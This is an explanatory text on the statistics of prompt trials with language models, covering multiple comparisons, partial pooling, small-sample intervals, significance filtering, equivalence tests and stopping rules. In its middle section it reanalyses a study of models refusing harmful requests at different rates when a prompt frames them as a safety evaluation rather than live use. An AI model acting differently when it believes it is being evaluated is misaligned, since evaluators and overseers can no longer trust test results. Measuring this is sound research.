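The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Eight models form 28 pairs. If all eight respond equally to the instruction and the researcher tests every pair at the 5% level, an average of 1.4 pairs will appear to differ by chance.

The next table assumes that the models' gains have independent errors of equal size. Its last column gives the sample needed to detect the pilot's 15-point difference after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons.

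| Models | Pairs | Chance of at least one false difference | Responses per cell with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | About 210 |
| 3 | 3 | 12% | About 280 |
| 5 | 10 | 29% | About 350 |
| 8 | 28 | 51% | About 420 |

The correction keeps the chance of finding any false difference at 5% or less, but comparing eight models takes about twice as many responses per cell as comparing two. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same guarantee. It tests the smallest p-value against 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest against 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that isn't significant.

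Making fewer comparisons saves more. A researcher who mainly wants to know whether a new model responds differently from seven older ones needs seven tests instead of 28. Another option is a single test of whether the gains vary more than chance would explain. For gains gₘ with standard errors sₘ, this test uses

Q = Σ(gₘ − ḡ)²/sₘ²,

where ḡ is the average gain, with more weight on the precise estimates. If k models all respond equally, Q has approximately a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. A significant result shows that some models differ, but not which ones.

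A researcher who sees the results and then tests only the highest gain against the lowest still has this problem, having in effect searched all 28 pairs. The same applies to searching through several behaviours or wordings for one on which two models differ.

This search is especially tempting when an instruction has no clear average effect. Gelman warns against relying on interactions to produce a finding in such a study, because the estimates are so noisy. With eight models and an instruction that does nothing, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one model's gain will be significant, and a researcher could easily mistake that gain for a real effect and try to explain it.

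### Estimating all the models together

A multilevel model analyses all the language models in one calculation instead of testing them pair by pair. It can use the earlier joint model of baselines and responses, with one more term:

aₘ + bₘx + cₛ + dₛx,

where aₘ is still a language model's baseline and bₘ its response to the instruction. The new term, dₛx, lets the instruction help more in some scenarios than in others. The multilevel part is the assumption that the values of bₘ come from a common distribution with an average of μ and a standard deviation of τ, which the analysis estimates from the data.

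This assumption leads to partial pooling, in which each language model's estimate moves towards the average of the group. The pooled estimate is approximately

w × (the model's own estimate) + (1 − w) × μ, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²),

where s is the standard error of the model's own estimate. A precise estimate hardly moves, while a noisy one moves a lot.

Suppose a third model, Z, goes from 4 good responses out of 20 to 15 out of 20. Its odds ratio is 12, far above X's and Y's, but the logarithm of that ratio (2.48) has a standard error of 0.76. Suppose also that the average effect across a larger group of models is 0.5 in log-odds, with a true standard deviation of 0.8. Partial pooling then gives Z's own data a weight of 0.52 and reduces its odds ratio from 12 to about 4.7. If Z had shown the same rates on 500 scenarios, the weight would be 0.97 and the odds ratio about 11.

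Extreme estimates from small samples are usually partly due to chance, so partial pooling makes them more accurate on average by moving them toward the overall mean. It also reduces false differences when comparing many models, because the highest and lowest estimates move closer together. However, if model Z really is exceptional, partial pooling will underestimate its response until there is enough data.

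The method works best with many models. X and Y alone provide almost no information about τ, so the result depends mostly on the researcher's assumption about it. In that case, the direct test of the difference of gains is more transparent. The method gives results in log-odds, but a developer will usually want percentage points. The researcher can get these by calculating each model's predicted score under both prompts and subtracting one from the other.

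*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes HiBayES, one framework for this kind of analysis, as a set of Bayesian multilevel models with partial pooling. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. The result is a probability distribution over possible effects, so a researcher could report, for example, an 85% probability that the instruction helps X more than Y.

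Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that the priors in HiBayES contain very little information and so leave out what researchers already know. They instead run the analysis with a range of priors and report the range of answers. This would be a useful check in a prompt trial with few models, because a conclusion that changes with the prior has little support from the data.

Another option is an ordinary logistic regression on all the responses, with standard errors clustered by question. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, use one to analyse how eight models interpret implied meanings in English and Chinese. They test whether the effect of a prompting method depends on the type of question. Model size enters the regression only as an adjustment to the overall score, so the test measures an average effect over the eight models and doesn't show which of them responds most. When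 they compare models of Chinese and English origin, they also repeat the analysis leaving out one model at a time, which shows whether one unusual model is responsible for the whole difference.

### A pilot with 20 requests and three frames

In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models respond differently when a prompt describes a request as part of a safety evaluation. They wrote 20 requests, ranging from harmless tasks to instructions for making weapons, and worded each in two ways. A sentence before each request presented it as part of "an internal safety evaluation", as a message from a live user (the deployment frame), or as a standalone request. Each model responded seven times to every combination, giving 840 responses per model. The models are open ones that are either small or older, so the results are weak evidence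 about current leading systems.

The main analysis tests whether the effect of the evaluation frame, relative to the deployment frame, differs between OLMo-3-Instruct and four other models. The intervals in the table come from the published standard errors.

| Model | Change in refusals with the evaluation frame | Difference from OLMo-3-Instruct, in log-odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-Instruct (7B) | +4.3 points | – |
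| Mistral-Small-3.2 (24B) | −15.0 points | −0.79 (−1.23 to −0.35) |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | −8.9 points | −0.54 (−0.99 to −0.09) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −19.6 points | −1.15 (−1.46 to −0.85) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −7.1 points | −0.48 (−0.89 to −0.06) |

All four intervals exclude zero. When Burnat and Davidson tested each model separately, the frame had no significant effect on OLMo, Phi or Llama-3.1-70B, yet its effects on Phi and Llama-3.1-70B differ significantly from its effect on OLMo. Separate tests would have missed these differences, although the two analyses also used different statistical methods.

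All four results use OLMo as the reference, so they are not independent confirmations. If OLMo happened to refuse unusually often under the evaluation frame, all four differences would be too large. About half of OLMo's outputs on the more harmful requests were also empty, and the judge was instructed to count an empty output as a refusal. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how often OLMo produced no text, rather than how cautious it was.

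Burnat and Davidson also compared the models on how often they complied with harmful requests, making eight comparisons in all. They found seven significant at the 5% level but reported no correction for multiple comparisons. Three remain significant after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction: refusals for Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B, and harmful compliance for Phi.

Twenty requests are also very few for measuring a rare behaviour. OLMo complied with a harmful request in 48 of its 840 responses, and 29 of those 48 were to a single request. Replacing that request could have changed every comparison of harmful compliance.

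The choice of judge also had a large effect. When Burnat and Davidson used a different safety classifier to decide which responses were harmful, only Llama-3.1-8B still differed significantly from OLMo (p = 0.036). Testing more requests would not resolve this disagreement, because the two judges measured somewhat different things. The new one sometimes marked refusals as unsafe because they mentioned the dangerous topic.

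The paper describes the frame's effect as weaker on Llama-3.1-70B (an estimated 7.1 points) than on Llama-3.1-8B (19.6 points). Only the effect on the 8B model is significant on its own. The published analysis compares each model with OLMo, not with the other Llama model, so it doesn't directly test whether the two effects differ.

Another comparison shows how much an interval depends on the statistical method. Burnat and Davidson also tested whether training OLMo to follow instructions had changed its response to the evaluation frame relative to the standalone frame. For refusals, a regression that allowed for correlated responses gave a difference of 0.48 in log-odds, with an interval from just below zero to 0.96. Resampling the 20 requests gave an interval from 0.04 to 1.03. A Bayesian multilevel model gave a much narrower interval, from 0.39 to 0.94.

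The narrow interval is probably too optimistic. Burnat and Davidson note that their method of fitting the Bayesian model can understate uncertainty in small samples. The model also had a separate baseline for each request but a single frame effect for all of them, which leaves out the dₛx term. Variation in that effect between requests is one of the main reasons why another 20 requests might give a different answer.

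They plan a full study with 480 requests. From the pilot results for OLMo, they estimate that detecting the frames' effects on that model would take between 103 and 884 paired observations, depending on the effect. These estimates do not cover differences between models. Detecting a difference smaller than the effect itself would take considerably more observations.

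## What a small pilot can and cannot show

The pilot used 20 scenarios per model, so it had little chance of detecting even a 20-point gain. The choice of confidence interval formula also matters with so few responses.

### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested how well the interval works on small samples by simulating 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, with true pass rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and counting how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

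One reason is that the interval has zero width when a model passes or fails every item, because p(1 − p) is then zero. In this simulation, every possible number of passes is equally likely. With three items, half of the datasets will be all passes or all failures, so the "95%" interval can contain the true pass rate at most half the time. With 20 items, this happens for 2 of the 21 possible counts, so coverage is at most about 90%.

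Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error at that true rate instead of at the observed score. Its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)]/(1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share of good responses, n is the number of responses and z is 1.96. The Bayesian version starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. After g good responses and f failures, the probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + g and 1 + f, and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 20 responses, the two methods agree to the nearest percentage point.

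| Good responses | Usual interval | Wilson or Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% |
| 14 of 20 | 50% to 90% | 48% to 85% |
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

A perfect score on 20 scenarios is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 84%, or one failure in six responses. *The role and interpretation of pilot studies in clinical research* (Leon, Davis and Kraemer, 2011) gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the true rate of an event that never occurred in a sample of size n. For 20 responses, that limit is 15%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 responses without a failure.

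For a gain, Bowyer and colleagues mention Newcombe's hybrid score interval as better than the usual one, though standard software libraries don't include it. A researcher can calculate it from the Wilson limits. If these are l₀ and u₀ under the control prompt and l₁ and u₁ with the instruction, the lower and upper limits for the gain are

(p₁ − p₀) − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₀ − p₀)²]

and

(p₁ − p₀) + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₀ − l₀)²].

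This gives intervals of −10 to 45 points for X and −15 to 26 for Y, compared with −10 to 50 and −11 to 21 by the usual method. Y's interval extends above 10 points because its true baseline could be well below 90%.

A Bayesian analysis of the pilot that assumes all true rates are equally likely beforehand gives a 90% probability that the instruction helps X, 70% that it helps Y, and about 79% that it helps X more than Y. These figures may be too optimistic, because gains of 50 points are quite plausible under that assumption. If earlier work suggested that the effects of such instructions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the probability that the instruction helps X would fall to 77%, and the best estimate of its gain would be 6 points instead of 20. Bowyer and colleagues assume equally likely rates so that only the data determine the interval, and they warn that a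 more specific assumption can be arbitrary.

The simulation favours the Bayesian intervals because they are calculated using the same distribution that the true rates were drawn from. However, when Bowyer and colleagues repeated it with models that mostly did well or mostly did badly, the Bayesian intervals generally still covered the true rate at least as often as the usual ones.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method is good enough when its assumptions hold, but argue that it's hard to know in advance when a sample is large enough. Because the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large samples, they see little reason to take the risk. This argument is convincing for a single score, where switching takes one line of code.

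Even with a better formula, related scenarios are not independent. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, the Wilson interval was unreliable, and clustered standard errors were also unreliable when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

### Why significant pilots overstate the effect

Suppose the instruction's true gain on X is 20 points. The standard error in the pilot is about 15 points, so the result is significant only if the observed gain is about 30 points or more. That requires at least six more good responses with the instruction than without it, while the true effect would produce four on average. Any significant improvement in this pilot would therefore overstate the true gain by at least half.

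Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign. For a true effect D and a standard error s, the power is

Φ(D/s − 1.96) + Φ(−D/s − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When D is positive, the second term is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, and dividing it by the power gives the share of significant results with the wrong sign. The next table applies these calculations to the pilot, keeping the standard error at 15.2 points.

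| True gain | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6% | 36 points | 7.2 | 18% |
| 10 points | 10% | 37 points | 3.7 | 4% |
| 20 points | 26% | 39 points | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| 40 points | 75% | 46 points | 1.2 | Almost none |

Statistically significant estimates from this pilot would average 36 to 39 points whether the true gain was 5 points or 20. Their size depends far more on the number of scenarios than on the strength of the instruction. Gelman and Carlin point out that researchers sometimes find a significant result from a small study especially impressive, when it is more likely to be exaggerated.

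*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that when power is below 50%, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. If the true gain in the pilot were 5 points, only about 42% of significant results would have an interval that included it.

The calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the study. Gelman and Carlin apply it to a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. Voting preferences barely moved during that election campaign, so Gelman and Carlin consider 2 points a generous guess at the true difference. If the true difference were 2 points, a study with the same standard error as the original would have 6% power, and its significant estimates would average 9.7 times the true difference in size. Using the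 study's own 17-point estimate as the true effect would have hidden both the low power and the exaggeration.

Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he would not typically use these tools because he prefers not to summarise results by their significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising because the original paper recommends the calculations both before and after data collection. The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results, so, as Gelman's reason suggests, researchers can largely avoid it by publishing every pilot with its interval, whatever the result.

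### Testing several instructions and reporting the best

Testing several instructions and picking the best exaggerates that instruction's effect, even if nobody calculates a p-value. Suppose a researcher writes ten instructions, none of which has any effect, and tests each on 20 scenarios with a model whose true score is 50%. The best of the ten will score 67% on average, an apparent gain of 17 points. There is a 45% chance that at least one will produce 14 or more good responses out of 20, as the instruction did on X.

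The same thing happens when a researcher repeatedly revises one instruction, reruns the scenarios each time and keeps the changes that raise the score. Some of the changes may be real improvements, but others will have raised the score by chance or will work only on those scenarios.

The solution is to choose the instruction on one set of scenarios, then test it against the control prompt on another. Collecting new responses to the old scenarios would remove the luck in individual responses, but not the advantage of an instruction written to fit those scenarios. In the final report, the researcher should state how many versions they tried and estimate the gain only from the second set. With 40 scenarios, for example, they could use 20 to choose the instruction and 20 to test it, though the test would then be as imprecise as the pilot.

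### Why the observed gain is a poor basis for planning

Researchers often run a pilot to decide how large the main study should be. If the true gain matched the 20 points observed for X, the main study would need 91 responses per prompt for 80% power. But the usual interval for that gain runs from about −10 to +50 points. With the same variances, detecting a true gain of 50 points would take only 15 responses per prompt, while a gain of 10 would take 361 and a gain of 5 would take 1,444. The interval also includes zero, in which case there would be no effect to detect at any sample size.

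In a similar example from medicine, Leon and colleagues describe a pilot with 18 patients per group that finds a d of 0.5, with an interval from −0.17 to 1.17. They calculate that the main trial would need between 12 and 576 patients per group. This range is too narrow, because the interval includes zero, so the required number has no upper limit.

Planning becomes even less reliable when only promising pilots lead to a larger study. If X's true gain is 20 points, a significant pilot will show about 39 on average. A researcher who plans for 39 points will collect 24 responses per prompt, which gives only a 30% chance of detecting the true gain. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives a similar example with a drug. In the first study, the drug appears to cut the risk of an event by 35%, so the researchers conclude that 500 patients will be enough for the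 second. The true reduction is 8%, the second trial's result is not significant, and people say the first result failed to replicate.

An unlucky pilot can instead lead researchers to abandon a useful instruction. With a true gain of 20 points, about one pilot in eight will show no improvement. *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (Kraemer, Mintz and colleagues, 2006) describes the two most likely outcomes of planning from pilots as giving up on worthwhile studies and running studies that are too small.

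It is better to plan for the smallest gain that would matter. NCCIH's *Pilot Studies*, guidance from a US government centre for health research, suggests asking the people affected what would make a difference to them. For a prompt intervention, the smallest gain that matters depends on how serious the failures are, how many people use the model, and whether the added text costs much or makes other behaviour worse. A developer who would adopt an instruction only for a gain of 10 points or more should plan for 10 points, whatever the pilot found.

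Gelman and Carlin object that the smallest important effect may be much larger than the true one. In the example, 361 responses per prompt would give only 13% power if the true gain were 3 points. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), significant estimates at that power are about 2.9 times too large on average, so they would put a 3-point gain at nearly 9 points. Missing a 3-point gain does little harm to a developer who doesn't need to detect gains that small, but a significant result could persuade them to adopt an instruction that isn't worth having. They should check whether most of the interval lies above 10 points, as well as whether it excludes zero.

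### What to learn from a pilot

Leon and colleagues argue that a pilot should test whether the methods of a larger study will work, and should include no significance tests. Ruling out significance tests is a little too strict for prompt interventions, because their effects can be very large. A pilot with 20 scenarios per prompt would almost certainly have detected the 57-point drop in sycophancy failures in *FIGS*. But when effects are of ordinary size, a pilot is more useful for checking the experiment's methods than for finding out whether the instruction works.

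The Boston University slides *Design considerations for pilot studies in clinical and translational research* (2018) report Kraemer's advice to use only the control group's results from a pilot when planning the sample size. This works well for X. Its baseline could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, but p(1 − p) would vary only between 0.21 and 0.25, so the required sample would hardly change. Y's baseline could be anywhere from 70% to 97%, where p(1 − p) varies about sevenfold, so the researcher needs more control responses from Y before planning its sample size. Y probably needs harder scenarios too, because its baseline may be close to the ceiling.

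A pilot gives a first estimate of the variances in the sample-size formula, but an estimate from 20 scenarios is imprecise. If the gains per scenario follow a bell curve, the true variance could be about 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate, and the required sample would change by the same factor. This error is large, but relying on the pilot's observed gain would cause a much larger one.

The pilot has only 80 responses, so one person could check the judge for errors by labelling them all and comparing the labels. If every label matched, the 95% upper bound on the judge's error rate would still be nearly 4%, by the rule of three. A few disagreements are often more informative, because they can show, for example, that the judge penalises short answers or confuses politeness with honesty.

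Some scenarios may be ambiguous, have two acceptable answers or cause the model to return nothing. The researcher should repair or remove these without checking which prompt did better on them. Otherwise, the remaining scenarios may favour the instruction.

Some medical researchers accept planning from pilots. *Pilot and feasibility studies come of age!* lists initial estimates for a sample size calculation among the legitimate objectives of such studies. This fits Kraemer's advice if the estimates are of baselines and variances rather than the effect itself.

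Leon and colleagues also advise against combining the pilot's results with those of the main study, because the methods have usually changed in between. In a prompt trial, combining them would also push the final estimate upwards if the researcher continued only because the pilot looked promising.

### Showing that an effect is small

Y's interval, from −15 to 26 points, includes both a serious loss of honesty and a large improvement, so the pilot doesn't show that the instruction does nothing for Y. Saying that the effect is smaller than 5 points in either direction is a much stronger claim than saying that a test found no effect, and supporting it requires an equivalence test.

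The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain larger than the margin and one to rule out a loss larger than the margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the effect lies within the margin. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin is equivalent. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

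By the usual formula, the 90% interval for Y's gain runs from −9 to 19 points, so the pilot could show equivalence only with a margin of more than 18 points. A margin that wide is almost meaningless for a model with only 10 points of headroom. A margin of 5 points, half of Y's failure rate, is more sensible. With that margin, if Y's true score is 90% under both prompts, the trial needs about 617 responses per prompt for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. A model with a true score of 50% would need about 1,713.

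An effect can be statistically significant but negligible. If a large trial finds a gain of 2 points with a 90% interval from 1 to 3, it rules out both zero and any gain above the 5-point margin. A trial can also rule out neither, as happened with Y in the pilot. Reporting the interval lets readers apply a different margin if they disagree with the researcher's choice.

A claim that two models respond equally needs the same test, applied to the difference between their gains. Extending the hybrid method to that difference gives an interval from −21 to 47 points in the pilot, so the pilot gives no basis for saying that X and Y respond equally.

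### Adding scenarios after looking at the results

Adding scenarios to an inconclusive pilot until the result becomes significant makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose an instruction has no effect, and a researcher tests it after every 20 scenarios and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. The chance of a false alarm is about 8% with up to two tests, 14% with up to five and 19% with up to ten.

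A researcher who wants to check the results along the way can schedule the checks in advance and use a stricter significance threshold for all of them. With five equally spaced checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. Stopping early for significance still exaggerates the estimated effect.

Another option, recommended in *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025), is to add responses until each model's Bayesian interval narrows to a width set in advance, whatever the result. The paper also advises against declaring a winner while two models' intervals overlap. This is strict, because two equally precise 95% intervals overlap unless the p-value for the difference is below about 0.006. The intervals describe performance on a fixed set of questions, so they don't include the uncertainty from choosing other questions.

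*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that automates this kind of stopping. After each group of responses, optstop fits a Bayesian model that allows for differences between scenarios. Once the interval is narrow enough, it can stop repeating a single scenario or end the whole test for that language model and task. As a fallback, it also stops when more data barely narrow the interval. The order of the responses must carry no information, so Pilditch recommends presenting the scenarios in random order. If the easy ones came first, the test could stop before reaching the hard ones.

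Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, most with 2,000 planned responses (200 items run ten times each). Each test ran to the end while the software recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping early would have cut the number of responses by 57% to 97% and changed the score by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 points at most. An error of two points matters little for a model's overall score, but it could hide a small gain from a prompt or make one appear where there is none. A prompt trial should therefore apply the stopping rule to the gain itself.

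These tests aimed for a 97% interval 5 points wide. At a pass rate near 50%, that width would require almost 1,900 independent responses, but every test with pass-or-fail scores stopped after about 800 or fewer. The test with a pass rate near 50% probably stopped under the fallback rule. Researchers who use the tool should therefore report the final interval and not assume that it reached the target width.

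Stopping by width can also go wrong near 0% or 100%. With the usual formula, a model that passes its first three scenarios has an interval of zero width, so the trial would end immediately. Bayesian and Wilson intervals avoid this, but they still narrow after a run of identical results, and the trial may stop before a rare failure appears. Optstop multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated score is below 1%, to avoid missing rare events, but makes no such adjustment near 100%. For an honesty trial, the researcher should therefore count dishonest responses as the event, so that the adjustment applies to a model that is almost always honest.

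For X, an interval of 10 points on either side of the gain would take about 177 responses per prompt, and an interval of 5 points would take about 707, assuming the pilot's variances and independent responses. If a researcher has seen the pilot's results and hadn't planned to extend it, the cleanest approach is to start again with new scenarios and a fixed stopping rule.

### A corrected report of the pilot

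A careful report of the invented pilot could read as follows.

We tested one wording of an honesty instruction against a neutral text of similar length, collecting one response from each model to each of 20 scenarios under each prompt. Good responses rose from 10 to 14 on X, a gain of 20 percentage points (95% interval −10 to 45), and from 18 to 19 on Y, a gain of 5 points (−15 to 26). The gains differed by 15 points (−21 to 47). All three intervals include zero, so we can't tell whether the instruction helps either model or whether it helps one more than the other. Y had only two failures under the control prompt, which left it little room to improve. We will check the judge's labels by hand, write harder scenarios and run a new trial large enough to detect a 10-point difference between the two models' gains.
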